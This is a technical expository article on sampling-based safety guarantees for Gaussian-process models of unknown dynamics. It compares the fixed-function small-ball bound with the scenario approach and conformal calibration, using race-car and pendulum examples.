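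Van der Vaart and van Zanten show that a draw from a Gaussian process has a positive probability of landing within any given distance of any function in the kernel's RKHS. A finite number of draws is therefore enough to approximate the true dynamics to any tolerance. Except in finite-dimensional cases, no draw will equal the true dynamics exactly, because draws are rougher than the functions in the RKHS and have probability zero of belonging to it.

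### The formula for M

For one coordinate of the state, a draw is within $\zeta$ of the truth with probability at least $e^{-(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}$. The coordinates are drawn independently, so for all $d_x$ of them the probabilities multiply. Requiring that $M$ independent draws all miss with probability at most $\delta$ then gives

$$M \;\ge\; \frac{\log \delta}{\log\left(1-\exp\left(-d_x\left(\tfrac12 B^2+\phi(\zeta)\right)\right)\right)} .$$

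Vignola and colleagues use this version for draws from the prior. The table shows the result for $\delta=0.05$ and an illustrative $\phi(\zeta)=3$. Their race car has seven state coordinates.

| | 1 coordinate | 4 coordinates | 7 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B=1$ | 98 | 3.6 million | $1.3\times10^{11}$ |
| $B=3$ | about 5,400 | $3\times10^{13}$ | $1.9\times10^{23}$ |

An exponent of 3 is also optimistic. In the earlier example with four coordinates, 50 steps and a slack of 1, the safety margin required a tolerance below 0.00002. Even if the prior standard deviation is only 0.1, the noise level in that example, a draw has a probability of 0.00016 of being within 0.00002 of zero at any one input. The probability of being that close everywhere can be no higher, so $\phi(\zeta)$ is at least 8.7. With $B=1$, the formula then requires at least $3\times10^{16}$ models. Vignola and colleagues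 acknowledge that the bound can be large and call it a conservative worst case. In practice they use 30 samples, or five with neural networks.

A better proof wouldn't reduce the required number of draws much. Van der Vaart and van Zanten also give an upper bound on the probability that a draw lands within $\zeta$ of $h$. The bound is $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ times $e^{-\|h'\|_k^2/2}$, where $h'$ is the function with the smallest norm within $\zeta$ of $h$. In the tyre-grip example this gives 0.031, so the true probability of 0.022 lies between two fairly close bounds. If the true dynamics are as far from the prior mean as $B$ allows, and no function within $\zeta$ of them has a much smaller norm, then getting a draw that close takes about as many draws as the formula gives.

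The user can reduce the number of sampled models by improving the prior model, which lowers $B$, or by leaving fewer coordinates of the dynamics unknown. Basic physics often gives the equations for some coordinates. For the pendulum, only the equation for the speed is unknown, so the factor $d_x$ drops from 2 to 1.

### Growth with the tolerance

How fast $\phi(\zeta)$ increases as $\zeta$ shrinks depends on the kernel and on $d$, the number of inputs to the unknown function. For the squared exponential kernel, whose draws are extremely smooth, $\phi(\zeta) \le C(\log(1/\zeta))^{1+d}$. For Matérn kernels, which have a smoothness parameter $\nu$ and allow rougher functions, $\phi(\zeta) \le C(1/\zeta)^{d/\nu}$. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability* takes both bounds from a 2011 paper by van der Vaart and van Zanten and derives the growth of the sample count:

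$$M = \mathcal{O}\left((1/\zeta)^{\,C(\log(1/\zeta))^{d}}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad M = \mathcal{O}\left(e^{\,C(1/\zeta)^{d/\nu}}\right).$$

With $p$ unknown parameters, as in the tyre-grip example, the number of models that must be drawn grows like $(1/\zeta)^p$. A squared exponential kernel therefore behaves like a model with roughly $(\log(1/\zeta))^d$ parameters, a number that rises slowly as the tolerance $\zeta$ shrinks. The increase is far steeper with a Matérn kernel.

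To see the difference, suppose that $\phi$ is 3 at a tolerance of 0.01 and grows exactly as the bounds allow. With one coordinate, $B=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives 98 draws. The next table shows the number of draws when the tolerance is halved to 0.005.

| Inputs to the unknown function | Squared exponential | Matérn, $\nu=5/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 475 | 915 |
| 9 | 970,000 | $3\times10^{16}$ |

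The race car has nine inputs. In both experiments of *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability*, the unknown part depends on only two.

The number of models needed also depends on the size of the domain. *Posterior Concentration for Gaussian Process Priors under Rescaled and Hierarchical Matérn* (2023) uses the fact that the small-ball probability rises with the kernel's length-scale, the distance over which function values stay correlated. Doubling the width of the domain has the same effect as halving the length-scale, because a draw can then stray from zero in more places.

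On an unbounded domain, a draw from one of these kernels has infinitely many nearly independent chances to exceed $\zeta$, so it almost surely does so somewhere. $\phi(\zeta)$ is then infinite, and no finite $M$ satisfies the formula. The theorem for cost budgets has to address this because Gaussian noise can move the state anywhere. Vignola and colleagues describe a kernel that first passes the state and action through a bounded, continuous map, so that it barely distinguishes between very distant states. They propose this to control the Lipschitz constant and the information gain, but it also keeps $\phi(\zeta)$ finite.

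### Finding the small-ball exponent in practice

The growth rates do not give a usable number because nobody states the constant $C$. *Hypothesis Testing for Nonlinear and Interactive Effects Using Additive Gaussian Processes* (2026) restates the Matérn bound without specifying $C$. The constant depends on the kernel's settings, which *Convergence Guarantees for Gaussian Process Means With Misspecified Likelihoods and Smoothness* (2020) describes as tedious to track through the proofs.

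Statisticians usually need these bounds only to find how fast a method learns as data accumulate, and constant factors do not matter for that. In *Variable Selection Consistency of Gaussian Process Regression* (2019), the upper and lower bounds behind the small-ball estimates differ by a logarithmic factor, but the main results still hold. Such a factor matters more for a sample count because $\phi$ is in the exponent. At a tolerance of 0.01, $\log(1/\zeta)$ is 4.6. If $\phi$ were larger by that factor, 14 instead of 3, the number of draws would rise from 98 to about 5 million.

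*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability* therefore estimates the exponent by simulation. The program draws many functions and counts how many stay within $\zeta$ of the mean. Since the coordinates are independent, it can count the passing draws for each coordinate separately. If 5 per cent of draws pass in each of four coordinates, a few thousand draws are enough to measure that rate, although only six in a million would pass in all four at once.

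The estimate of $\phi$ has errors that the failure probability $\delta$ does not include. Very small probabilities are hard to measure, since an event with a chance of one in a million will probably not occur in 100,000 draws. A program can also check a draw at only finitely many inputs and misses any large deviation between them, so it tends to count too many draws as close and underestimate $\phi$. For each coordinate in which the estimate is too low by 1, the computed $M$ is too small by a factor of 2.7.

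### Draws from the posterior

The formula above applies to draws from the prior, which ignore the data. Vignola and colleagues suggest that drawing from the posterior could reduce the number, because the posterior is usually a tighter approximation of the true dynamics. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability* proves its theorem for this case. For one unknown output $g^*$ with prior mean zero, posterior mean $\mu_D$ and $D$ data points, the requirement is

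$$M \;\ge\; \frac{\log(\delta/2)}{\log\left(1-e^{-(C_D+\phi(\zeta))}\right)} .$$

The constant $C_D$ replaces $B^2/2$. It is an upper bound on half the squared distance between $g^*$ and the posterior mean, measured in the norm that belongs to the posterior:

$$\|h\|_{k_D}^2 = \|h\|_k^2 + \frac{1}{\sigma_w^2}\sum_{i=1}^D h(z_i)^2 .$$

The added sum makes it expensive to differ from the mean at inputs where data exist, because posterior draws rarely do. The user can't compute this distance without knowing $g^*$. The theorem therefore substitutes the width of the confidence band for the unknown error at each data point, which gives

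$$C_D = \frac12\left[B^2 - \|\mu_D\|_k^2 + 2\beta_D\sum_{i=1}^D|\alpha_i|\,\sigma_D(z_i) + \frac{\beta_D^2}{\sigma_w^2}\sum_{i=1}^D\sigma_D^2(z_i)\right].$$

Here the $\alpha_i$ are the weights in $\mu_D(z)=\sum_i\alpha_i k(z_i,z)$, and $\beta_D$ scales the confidence band. The formula can be computed from the data and the assumed $B$. The bound on the distance fails with probability at most $\delta/2$, which leaves the other $\delta/2$ for the draws.

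Data can make this bound worse. In the earlier regression example, the kernel value is 1, the noise variance is 0.25 and the single observation lies 1 above the prior mean. With $B=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the scaling factor is about 4 and $C_D$ is 8.0, whereas $B^2/2$ was 0.5. If $\phi(\zeta)=3$, this one measurement raises the required number of draws from 98 to about 220,000.

Most of the increase comes from the last term, which contributes 6.4. Its sum can only grow as data accumulate, and so can $\beta_D$. The distance that $C_D$ is supposed to bound may be far smaller. If the measurement were exact, half its square would be only 0.1.

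The theorem has a second version for noise with a known bound, which uses that bound in place of the confidence band. When the data are free of noise, its constant reduces to

$$C_D = \tfrac12\left(B^2 - y^\top(K_D+\sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}y\right),$$

where $y$ holds the observed values and $\sigma_w^2$ is the noise variance assumed in the regression. This can only fall as data arrive, and in the example it is 0.1. Data therefore reliably improve this part of the bound when measurements are almost exact.

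The other part, $\phi(\zeta)$, does not improve in either version, because the last step of the proof replaces the posterior's small-ball probability with the prior's. The prior's is never larger, since posterior draws stay closer to their mean than prior draws do. In the tyre-grip example, let the prior standard deviation be 1 and the tolerance 0.2, and suppose that measurements have reduced the posterior standard deviation to 0.02, with the truth one posterior standard deviation from the mean. Almost every draw is then close enough, so one would be enough. The shift inequality requires 4 draws with the posterior's small-ball probability and 30 with the prior's, however precise the posterior becomes.

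*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability* omits this last step in its experiments and counts posterior draws to estimate $\phi$. The bound is still valid because it follows from the earlier lines of the proof, and the omission can make the required number of samples manageable. In a pendulum task with 36 data points and noise of at most 0.0001, 70 samples were enough for a tolerance of 0.002 and a confidence of 99.9 per cent. That corresponds to a chance of about 9 per cent that any one draw is close to the true dynamics everywhere.

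### Covering all functions instead

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find a model close to the truth. In the tyre-grip example, ten values spaced 0.4 apart from $-1.8$ to $1.8$ always include one within 0.2 of any true value between $-2$ and $2$. For five parameters, the corresponding grid has 100,000 points, whereas random sampling needs 580 million draws, which cluster around the mean and are often nearly identical.

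A covering is the equivalent of a grid for functions, a finite list such that every function with norm at most $B$ is within $\zeta$ of some function on the list. The length of the shortest list is the covering number, and its logarithm is the metric entropy. Van der Vaart and van Zanten relate the metric entropy to the small-ball probability by picking as many functions with norm at most $B$ as possible that are all at least $\zeta$ apart. The balls of radius $\zeta/2$ around these functions do not overlap, and by the shift inequality a draw lands in each ball with probability at least $e^{-(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta/2))}$. The probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so there are at most $e^{B^2/2+\phi(\zeta/2)}$ such functions. They also form a covering, because any function with norm at most $B$ that was not within $\zeta$ of one of them could have been added.

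For small tolerances, the shortest list is much shorter than this. If $\phi(\zeta)$ grows like $\zeta^{-\alpha}$, the metric entropy grows only like $\zeta^{-2\alpha/(2+\alpha)}$. For a Matérn kernel with $\nu=5/2$ and nine inputs, $\alpha$ is 3.6 and $2\alpha/(2+\alpha)$ is 1.3, so halving the tolerance multiplies $\phi$ by 12 but the metric entropy by only 2.4. Random sampling needs many more models because the draws are rougher than the functions they have to approximate.

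A covering would also give a stronger guarantee. It has no failure probability of its own, and it contains a close model for every function that the norm bound allows, so the guarantee would still hold for a car whose worn tyres had changed its dynamics within that bound. However, the entropy results show only that a short list exists, not which functions belong on it, whereas standard software can produce random draws from the kernel alone. The list would also still be far too long for most systems, since its length is exponential in the metric entropy.

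In 2022, Thomas Lew, Lucas Janson, Riccardo Bonalli and Marco Pavone treated the finite-dimensional case in *A simple and efficient sampling-based algorithm for general reachability analysis*. Simulating a finite number of parameter values normally gives too small a set, because the sample misses the extreme values. Their method guarantees a set that contains all reachable states and exceeds them by no more than a chosen tolerance. The proof uses random set theory, which treats the computed set as a random object. According to *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability*, the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of features in the model. A Gaussian process generally has infinitely many features, so the result does not carry over directly. The small-ball argument avoids counting features because it only has to capture the path of one fixed system. The number of samples it requires still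 grows exponentially, but with $\phi(\zeta)$ instead of the number of features.

### The car experiment

*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability* tests the effect of the number of sampled models on the simulated lane change in which the ellipsoids of Koller and colleagues grew too large to compute. The car's state is its two position coordinates, heading and speed. The speed equation is known, which leaves three unknown functions, each depending only on the heading and the steering angle. The Gaussian processes learn these functions from 45 noise-free data points on a regular grid. The car follows a fixed sequence of steering and acceleration commands for 51 steps of 60 milliseconds, about three seconds in all.

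The experiment uses the theorem in reverse, fixing the failure probability at 0.01 and the number of samples at 200, 20,000 or 20 million, then computing the tolerance that each number can guarantee. With 200 samples, the tolerance has to be loose enough that a single draw meets it with a probability of 2.3 per cent. With 20 million, it can be tighter, because a probability of about one in 4 million is enough. The tolerance sets the radius of the balls that make up the reachable set.

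The theorem guarantees that each of the three sets contains the true path with a probability of at least 99 per cent, so 200 samples give the same guarantee as 20 million. As the number of samples rises, the balls shrink and the set fits more tightly around the paths the car could really take. Once the set fits inside the track, a controller can certify the lane change as safe. Beyond a certain number of samples, however, the tolerance hardly falls any further.

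The sample count is low because the task has only two inputs and three unknown functions. The commands came from an optimisation on the true dynamics, so the experiment tests how well the sets predict the car's path. It does not test whether a controller could use the sets to find the manoeuvre. Even for this task, the largest set requires about a billion evaluations of sampled models for a single sequence of commands, and a controller searching for a good sequence has to evaluate many sequences.

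## What changes if the true system is assumed to be a random draw

The sample counts are so high because the true dynamics are a fixed function and some sample has to land close to it by chance. An older group of methods assumes instead that the true system is a random draw from the same distribution as the samples. The true system and the $M$ samples are then interchangeable, so if a policy is unsafe on exactly one of these $M+1$ systems, each is equally likely to be the unsafe one. A policy chosen in advance therefore has at most a $1/(M+1)$ chance of being safe on every sample but unsafe on the true system. To keep this chance to at most 5 per cent, 19 samples are enough, however many state coordinates the system has. The constraint also needs no safety margin, because no sample has to be close to the true system.

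In practice, though, the controller picks its policy after seeing the samples. An optimiser often finds a policy that only just passes on them, and such a policy is more likely to fail on a system outside the sample. Most of the theory deals with this problem.

### The scenario approach

In *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, Calafiore and Campi (2006) consider a design problem with a very large or infinite number of constraints, one for each system the engineer considers possible. They draw $M$ systems at random and look for the best design that satisfies the constraints for all $M$. They then bound the violation probability, the chance that this design violates the constraint for a new system drawn from the same distribution.

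The theorem applies to convex problems, in which any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Let $q$ be the number of decision variables, $\varepsilon$ the violation probability that the engineer will tolerate and $\delta$ the chance of an unrepresentative sample. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give the condition

$$M \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + q\right).$$

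With 10 decision variables, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the bound requires 953 samples. Reducing $\delta$ to $10^{-12}$ adds only 553 samples, but halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the number required.

Campi and colleagues design a compensator that reduces the effect of a measurable disturbance on a system with four uncertain coefficients. The decision variables are the compensator's two gains and the worst output variance over the samples. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 10^{-10}$, they draw 5,206 versions of the system and obtain a worst variance of 1.16. The variance is then at most 1.16 for at least 99 per cent of all versions, except for a one in 10 billion chance that the sample was misleading.

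For the example with 10 variables, the earliest bound, $q/(\varepsilon\delta)$, requires 200 million samples. *A new bound on the generalization rate of sampled convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2004) reduced this to 2,049. In 2008, Campi and Garatti proved a condition that lowers it to about 640. Some convex problems meet that condition with equality, so no bound that holds for all convex problems can be lower.

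Many designs violate their constraints less often than their bound allows. Calafiore and Campi computed a stabilising controller with a tolerated violation probability of 1 per cent, then tested it on 6 million fresh samples. The controller violated the constraints on about one in 87,000 of them.

### Why the optimiser's freedom counts

The number of decision variables matters because it limits how many samples can determine the design. In a convex problem with $q$ variables, at most $q$ of the sampled constraints determine the optimum, and removing any other one leaves it unchanged. For instance, the optimum of a linear problem with two variables typically lies at a corner where two constraints meet.

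Calafiore and Campi build their proof on this fact. Take any group of $q$ samples and the design that this group alone would produce. Suppose this design fails on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all systems. It can only be the final design if it happens to pass on the other $M-q$ samples, which has a probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^{M-q}$. Adding this up over all possible groups shows that the final design is bad with a probability of at most

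$$\binom{M}{q}(1-\varepsilon)^{M-q}.$$

If the design is fixed before the samples are drawn, the corresponding probability is $(1-\varepsilon)^M$, and 270 samples are enough in the example. Optimising 10 variables on the samples raises this number to about 640. By the simple formula, a neural network policy with 10,000 weights would need about 400,000 samples, even if its optimisation problem were convex.

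The fixed-function guarantee has no such term. It needs more samples as the number of unknown functions grows, while the scenario approach needs more as the policy becomes more flexible.

### Non-convex problems

Most safe-control problems are not convex. The race car can pass the tyres on the left or on the right, but an average of the two routes hits them. The theorem does not apply to these problems, because more than $q$ samples can determine the solution.

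*The scenario approach* (Campi, Carè and Garatti, 2021) gives an example that amounts to choosing the point on an interval that is as far as possible from all sampled points. The problem has two decision variables, the position and the distance, but with six well-spread samples the solution depends on all six. Removing any one of them, even one far from the original solution, merges two gaps into a wider one, and the best position moves there.

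One remedy is to compute the guarantee after solving the problem. The engineer finds the smallest number $s$ of samples that would have produced the same solution, and a formula turns $s$ into a bound on the violation probability. Campi and colleagues state that this works for any problem, convex or not. With 1,000 samples and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the bound is about 3 per cent if six samples determine the solution and about 28 per cent if 200 do. If all 1,000 do, the bound is 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing. Because $s is known only after the problem is solved, the engineer can't know in advance how many samples will be enough. Finding $s$ is also harder without convexity, because the engineer must look beyond the constraints that the solution only just satisfies.

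A second remedy is to bound the violation probability of every possible design at once. This requires the set of designs to have a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of success and failure the designs can produce. Calafiore and Campi warn that the VC dimension can be infinite even with few decision variables.

Testing the finished policy on fresh samples is often simpler. Because the policy is fixed before the test, the count of 270 applies whatever the policy's structure. If the policy fails, the controller can compute another and test it on new samples. Allowing for 100 such attempts raises the number of samples per test only from 270 to 360. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* develops this kind of procedure and treats the ordinary scenario approach as the extreme case where a single attempt has to succeed.

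### What the guarantee means for one system

A violation probability of 5 per cent describes a distribution of systems, but the controller runs on only one of them. In the earlier tyre-grip example, the true grip lies 2 standard deviations above its posterior mean. Suppose a policy fails whenever the grip is more than 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. It meets the 5 per cent level because it fails on only 4.5 per cent of draws. But the real car's grip is above that threshold, so the policy is unsafe on it in every episode.

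The violation probability applies to the real car only if the car's dynamics are themselves a random draw from the distribution. Campi and colleagues leave open whether the distribution represents how likely each situation is or only how much importance the engineer attaches to it. In the second case, the violation probability is not the chance that a violation will occur.

With a Gaussian process, the random-draw assumption means that the true system $f^*$ was drawn from the prior. The posterior is then the correct distribution of $f^*$ given the data, and a policy that is unsafe on 5 per cent of posterior draws has a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe on the real system.

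An example with a single unknown number shows how this can mislead. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the controller makes one measurement with noise of standard deviation 1. It then forms the usual 95 per cent interval from the posterior. If the true value is drawn from the prior, the interval contains it in 95 per cent of cases. This figure is an average over true values, weighted by the prior. The interval contains a true value fixed at 0 in over 99 per cent of repeated experiments, but one fixed at 3 in only 41 per cent, because the prior pulls the estimate towards 0.

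The fixed-function guarantee covers the value 3 if the assumed norm bound $B$ is at least 3. Assuming a norm bound doesn't imply that the system is a random draw, or vice versa, since draws from most Gaussian processes lie outside the kernel's RKHS and so satisfy no norm bound.

### Samples from a real population

The random-draw assumption is much weaker when the samples are real systems rather than the output of a model, because nobody has to know the distribution. Campi and colleagues show this with a simulated medical example, where the result of a cheap test is used to predict that of an invasive one. They fit the narrowest band of constant width, around a straight line, that contains the results of all 100 patients. With 99.92 per cent confidence, the probability that a new patient falls outside the band is below 11 per cent.

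They repeated the simulation 1,000 times under each of two different relationships between the tests. One relationship was curved, so the straight line fitted badly and the band was wide. The violation probability still had exactly the same distribution in both cases, so the wrong model made the prediction less useful but didn't invalidate the guarantee. Samples from a Gaussian process don't have this protection, because a wrong prior changes the population they come from.

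*High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to whole environments. Its algorithms train on a set of accessible environments and give probabilistic guarantees of safety in new ones from the same distribution. These guarantees suit a robot that will work in many buildings, provided the training buildings are a fair sample of them, but they do not certify the robot for one particular building.

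The assumption is also natural for disturbances that change at every step. In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) assume that the dynamics are known but the distribution of the disturbances is not. They look for a barrier function, which is positive only at safe states and, if positive, stays positive after one step of the dynamics. In one version of the method, they impose this one-step condition for every safe state but only for the sampled disturbances, and then bound the probability that a new disturbance breaks it. Because a new disturbance is drawn at every step, this is the probability that the disturbance at a given step breaks the condition.

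Umlauft, Beckers and Hirche applied the scenario approach to Gaussian process models in 2018. With this approach, the samples are functions, as in the newer methods, but the guarantee again depends on the true dynamics being another draw from the model.

### Calibrating a confidence band

Conformal prediction bounds a prediction error by assuming that past and future cases are interchangeable. Suppose a model makes 99 predictions on held-out data. If the next case is interchangeable with these, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so the probability that it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99 errors is at least 95 per cent. This bound requires no model of how the errors arise. But a learning controller easily breaks the assumption of interchangeability, because each change of policy takes the system to new states, for which the old errors may not be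 representative.

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, replace the held-out data with posterior draws. They want to find all the states from which some control can keep the system out of an unsafe region for a given time. Their system runs in continuous time, so the dynamics $f(x,u)$ give its velocity. The dynamics enter this calculation only through the Hamiltonian

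$$H(x,p) = \max_u\, p^\top f(x,u),$$

which is the fastest rate at which any control can move the state in direction $p$. If the calculation underestimates $H$ everywhere, the computed safe set lies inside the true one. Oh and colleagues therefore use the lower bound

$$\hat H(x,p) = \max_u \left\{ p^\top \mu(x,u) - \beta\sqrt{p^\top \Sigma(x,u)\, p} \right\},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the posterior mean and covariance of the velocity. The bound is valid if $\beta$ is at least as large as the biggest error of the posterior mean anywhere, measured in posterior standard deviations. Nobody can compute that error for the true dynamics, but a program can compute it for a sampled function:

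1. The program draws 1,000 functions from the posterior and records the biggest error of each one over a grid of states and controls.
2. It sorts the 1,000 values and, for a failure probability of 0.1, uses the 901st smallest as $\beta$.
3. It computes the safe set with the resulting lower bound on $H$.

If the true dynamics are one more draw from the posterior, their largest error exceeds this $\beta$ with probability at most 100/1001. The samples determine only $\beta$, and the calculation then allows for every function inside the band, so the guarantee covers any control and giving the optimiser more freedom does not require more samples. The drawback, shared with the worst-case approach, is that the assumed error can change arbitrarily from one state to the next.

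In the first experiment, the true dynamics are a draw from the prior, with two state coordinates and one control, and the program receives 100 noise-free observations. The computed set contains 78.8 per cent of the true safe set for a failure probability of 0.5 and 68.3 per cent for 0.001. An earlier method, which limits the unknown velocities with a single Lipschitz constant, recovers 51.3 per cent, even with a constant computed from the true dynamics.

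These percentages come from a single system, which Oh and colleagues picked from three draws because its safe sets were the clearest to display. They also checked calibration on 10,000 further posterior draws, and the band contained 90.0 per cent of them, against a target of 90. This confirms the calculation but can't test the assumption, because the check uses functions from the same posterior. The guarantee also applies only at the 15,129 grid points. Their alternative formula for $\beta$ covers the continuous domain but reduces the recovered share to between 48.7 and 69.8 per cent.

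A second experiment uses a random polynomial system that does not come from the prior. With 50 observations and a failure probability of 0.1, the method recovers 92.4 per cent of the true safe set with a squared exponential kernel and 57.0 per cent with a rougher Matérn kernel, compared with 11.4 per cent for the Lipschitz method. All the computed sets lie inside the true safe set. With the Matérn kernel, the largest error of the posterior mean was 4.30, just below the calibrated limit of 4.44. The program calibrated $\beta$ on only 10,000 of 100 million grid points, so the theorem for the whole grid does not formally cover this result.

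### Choosing between the assumptions

For a single system, averaging over the draw of the samples simplifies the scenario bound. In a convex problem, the average violation probability is at most $q/(M+1)$. If the true system is also a draw, this average is its overall chance of being unsafe. With $q=10$ decision variables and $M=199$ samples, the bound is 5 per cent. The table compares this bound with the fixed-function guarantee for a system with seven unknown functions, $B=1$ and an illustrative small-ball exponent of 3.

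| | The true system is a random draw | The true system is a fixed function |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | The sampling distribution is the one that produced the system | The prior model's error has norm at most $B$ |
| Models for a 5 per cent chance of failure | 199 | $1.3\times10^{11}$ |
| What raises the number | More decision variables, a lower chance of failure | More unknown functions, a larger $B$, a smaller tolerance $\zeta$ |
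| Safety margin | None | Depends on $\zeta$ |
| Non-convex policy search | Requires a weaker bound or fresh samples | Makes no difference |

Assuming a random draw can require more samples than treating the true system as a fixed function. The number of samples grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ under the random-draw assumption, whereas it grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$ for a fixed function. For a 0.1 per cent chance of failure, the scenario bound with 10 decision variables requires 9,999 samples. In the pendulum task described earlier, with one unknown function and very precise data, 70 samples were enough for the same confidence without assuming a random draw.

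Repeated learning can require more samples. If the controller draws new samples and computes a new policy in each of 100 episodes, the failure probabilities can add up. Keeping the total at 5 per cent then takes 19,999 samples per episode. The fixed-function theorem of Vignola and colleagues covers all episodes with one initial draw.

The random-draw assumption is reasonable for a manufacturer that tests a sample of its cars and wants one controller for the whole fleet, or for a medical device that must suit a population of patients. It can also be reasonable for a single machine if engineers have fitted the prior to many comparable machines. It is hard to defend when they chose the kernel for convenience and have no comparable earlier systems, because the stated probability then describes an imaginary population. For a single machine whose failure would be serious, a norm bound is the more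 cautious choice if engineers can justify its value and few enough functions are unknown for the sampling to be feasible.

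## Updating the sampled models as data arrive

If the race car pulls hard to the right in one sample, the controller will keep its distance from any tyre on that side, even if the real car drives straight. Data from the real car should eventually lift this restriction. But the safety proof depends on a sample that is close to the real car, and the controller can't identify which one it is, so any update meant for the bad models must keep that sample close.

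The controller can update the sampled models in three ways as data arrive. It can clip the models to the range of values the data still allow, remove models whose predictions turn out wrong, or replace the whole set with new draws.

### Clipping the models

Vignola and colleagues draw $M$ models from the prior before the first episode and never replace them. At the start of each episode $n$, their algorithm fits the Gaussian process to all the data so far and clips every model to the new confidence band:

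$$f^m_{n,j}(z) = \mathrm{clip}\left(f^m_{n-1,j}(z),\;\; \mu_{n,j}(z)-\beta_n\sigma_{n,j}(z),\;\; \mu_{n,j}(z)+\beta_n\sigma_{n,j}(z)\right).$$

Model values inside the band stay the same, and values outside it move to the nearest edge. Vignola and colleagues call this truncation. Each episode starts with the previous episode's truncated models, so the models stay inside every band computed so far.

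Clipping preserves the close model because it never moves a sample further from the truth. Suppose that, for one state coordinate at one input, the band runs from 2 to 5 and the true value is 4. A sample at 6.5 moves to 5, which reduces its distance from the truth from 2.5 to 1. A sample at 1 moves to 2, and its distance falls from 3 to 2. A sample at 4.1 doesn't move. Because the true value lies inside the band, a sample outside the band moves towards the truth and never passes it. This holds at every input and for every coordinate, so a model that was within $\zeta$ of $f^*$ everywhere still is.

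The argument fails if the true value lies outside the band. If the band ran from 5 to 7, clipping would move the good sample from 4.1 to 5, which is ten times as far from the true value of 4. The $1-2\delta$ guarantee includes a probability of $\delta$ for this case.

Removing every model that leaves the band, as an earlier predictive controller did, is riskier than clipping. Suppose $\zeta$ is 0.1, the true value is 4.95 and the close model's value is 5.02. That value is slightly outside the band from 2 to 5, so the controller would remove the model, whereas clipping only moves the value to 5. Removal would also soon empty the set, because a draw from the prior is unlikely to stay inside a narrow band at every input.

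Clipping makes limited use of the data, however. Suppose the prior standard deviation at some input is 1, the data have reduced the posterior standard deviation to 0.02, and $\beta_n$ is 8.2. The band then extends 0.164 to each side of the posterior mean. If the posterior mean is close to the prior mean, only about 13 per cent of the prior draws fall inside the band. The other 87 per cent are clipped to its edges, more than eight posterior standard deviations from the mean, where a posterior draw would almost never fall. A clipped set is therefore very cautious, and becomes less so only as the band narrows.

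### Removing falsified models

The predictive controller in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* draws its models once from the posterior, given an initial set of data. At every step it plans a sequence of $H$ inputs, and each model predicts its own path under these inputs. The controller applies the first input, measures the new state and then checks every model:

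1. It simulates the model again from the measured state, using the rest of the old plan.
2. It compares the new path with the path that the same model predicted one step earlier.
3. If the two paths differ by more than a threshold $c_i$ at any state $i$ of the new path, it removes the model for good.

The thresholds must be large enough for a model within $\zeta$ of the truth to pass every time. The new path begins at the measured state, which the old path predicted one step ahead. For such a model, the prediction is off by at most $\|B_d\|(\zeta+\bar w)$, where $\bar w$ is the noise bound, so $c_0$ is set to $\|B_d\|(\zeta+\bar w)$.

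From then on, both paths follow the same model under the same inputs. If they followed the true dynamics, the distance between them would grow by at most a factor $L$ per step. The close model differs from the true dynamics by at most $\|B_d\|\zeta$ on each path, which adds up to $2\|B_d\|\zeta$ at every step. Therefore

$$c_i = L^i\,\|B_d\|(\zeta+\bar w) + 2\|B_d\|\zeta\left(1+L+\dots+L^{i-1}\right).$$

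The noise appears only in the first term because the controller simulates both paths without it. For the pendulum from the earlier sections, with $\zeta=0.002$, $\bar w=0.0001$, $L=0.96$ and $\|B_d\|=1$, the threshold is 0.0021 for the measured state and 0.035 for the state ten steps later.

If the initial draw contains a close model, that model passes every check, so the original failure probability $\delta$ applies to the entire run, however long it lasts. A wrong model can also pass every check, for instance if its errors are at states that the system never approaches. The controller doesn't refit the Gaussian process, so it uses new measurements only to remove models.

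### Recursive feasibility

A controller that has a safe plan now may find no acceptable plan at the next step, leaving it with no action known to be safe. Recursive feasibility rules this out. It means that if the planning problem has a solution at one step, it also has one at the next.

To achieve it, the controller requires every plan to end in a terminal safe set. From any state in this set, a known terminal input keeps the system inside the set under every sampled model, with some room to spare. For the pendulum, the terminal set is a region around the upright position. The controller also requires predicted state $i$ to lie inside the allowed region by at least $\xi_i = c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_{i-1}$, and the final state to lie inside the terminal set by at least $c_{H-1}$.

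Suppose a plan meets these conditions for all models. At the next step, the controller can drop the input already applied and add the terminal input at the end. For each model that remains, the new state $i$ is within $c_i$ of the old state $i+1$, which was inside the allowed region by at least $\xi_{i+1} = \xi_i + c_i$. The new state is therefore inside by at least the required margin $\xi_i$. By the same reasoning, the second-to-last state of the new path lies in the terminal set, and the terminal input keeps the last state there with the required margin. The shifted plan is therefore feasible, and the controller can look for a better one.

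This argument needs the bound $c_i$ to hold for every model in the set, so the controller has to remove any model that violates it. Suppose that in one wrong model the car pulls to the right and the left side of the road is icy. Under this model, the planned path never reaches the ice. The real car drives straight and reaches a place that is icy in the model. From there, the model predicts that the rest of the plan will end in a skid. If the controller kept this model, it might not find any plan that is safe under all the models. The check removes the model because its new path is far from its old one.

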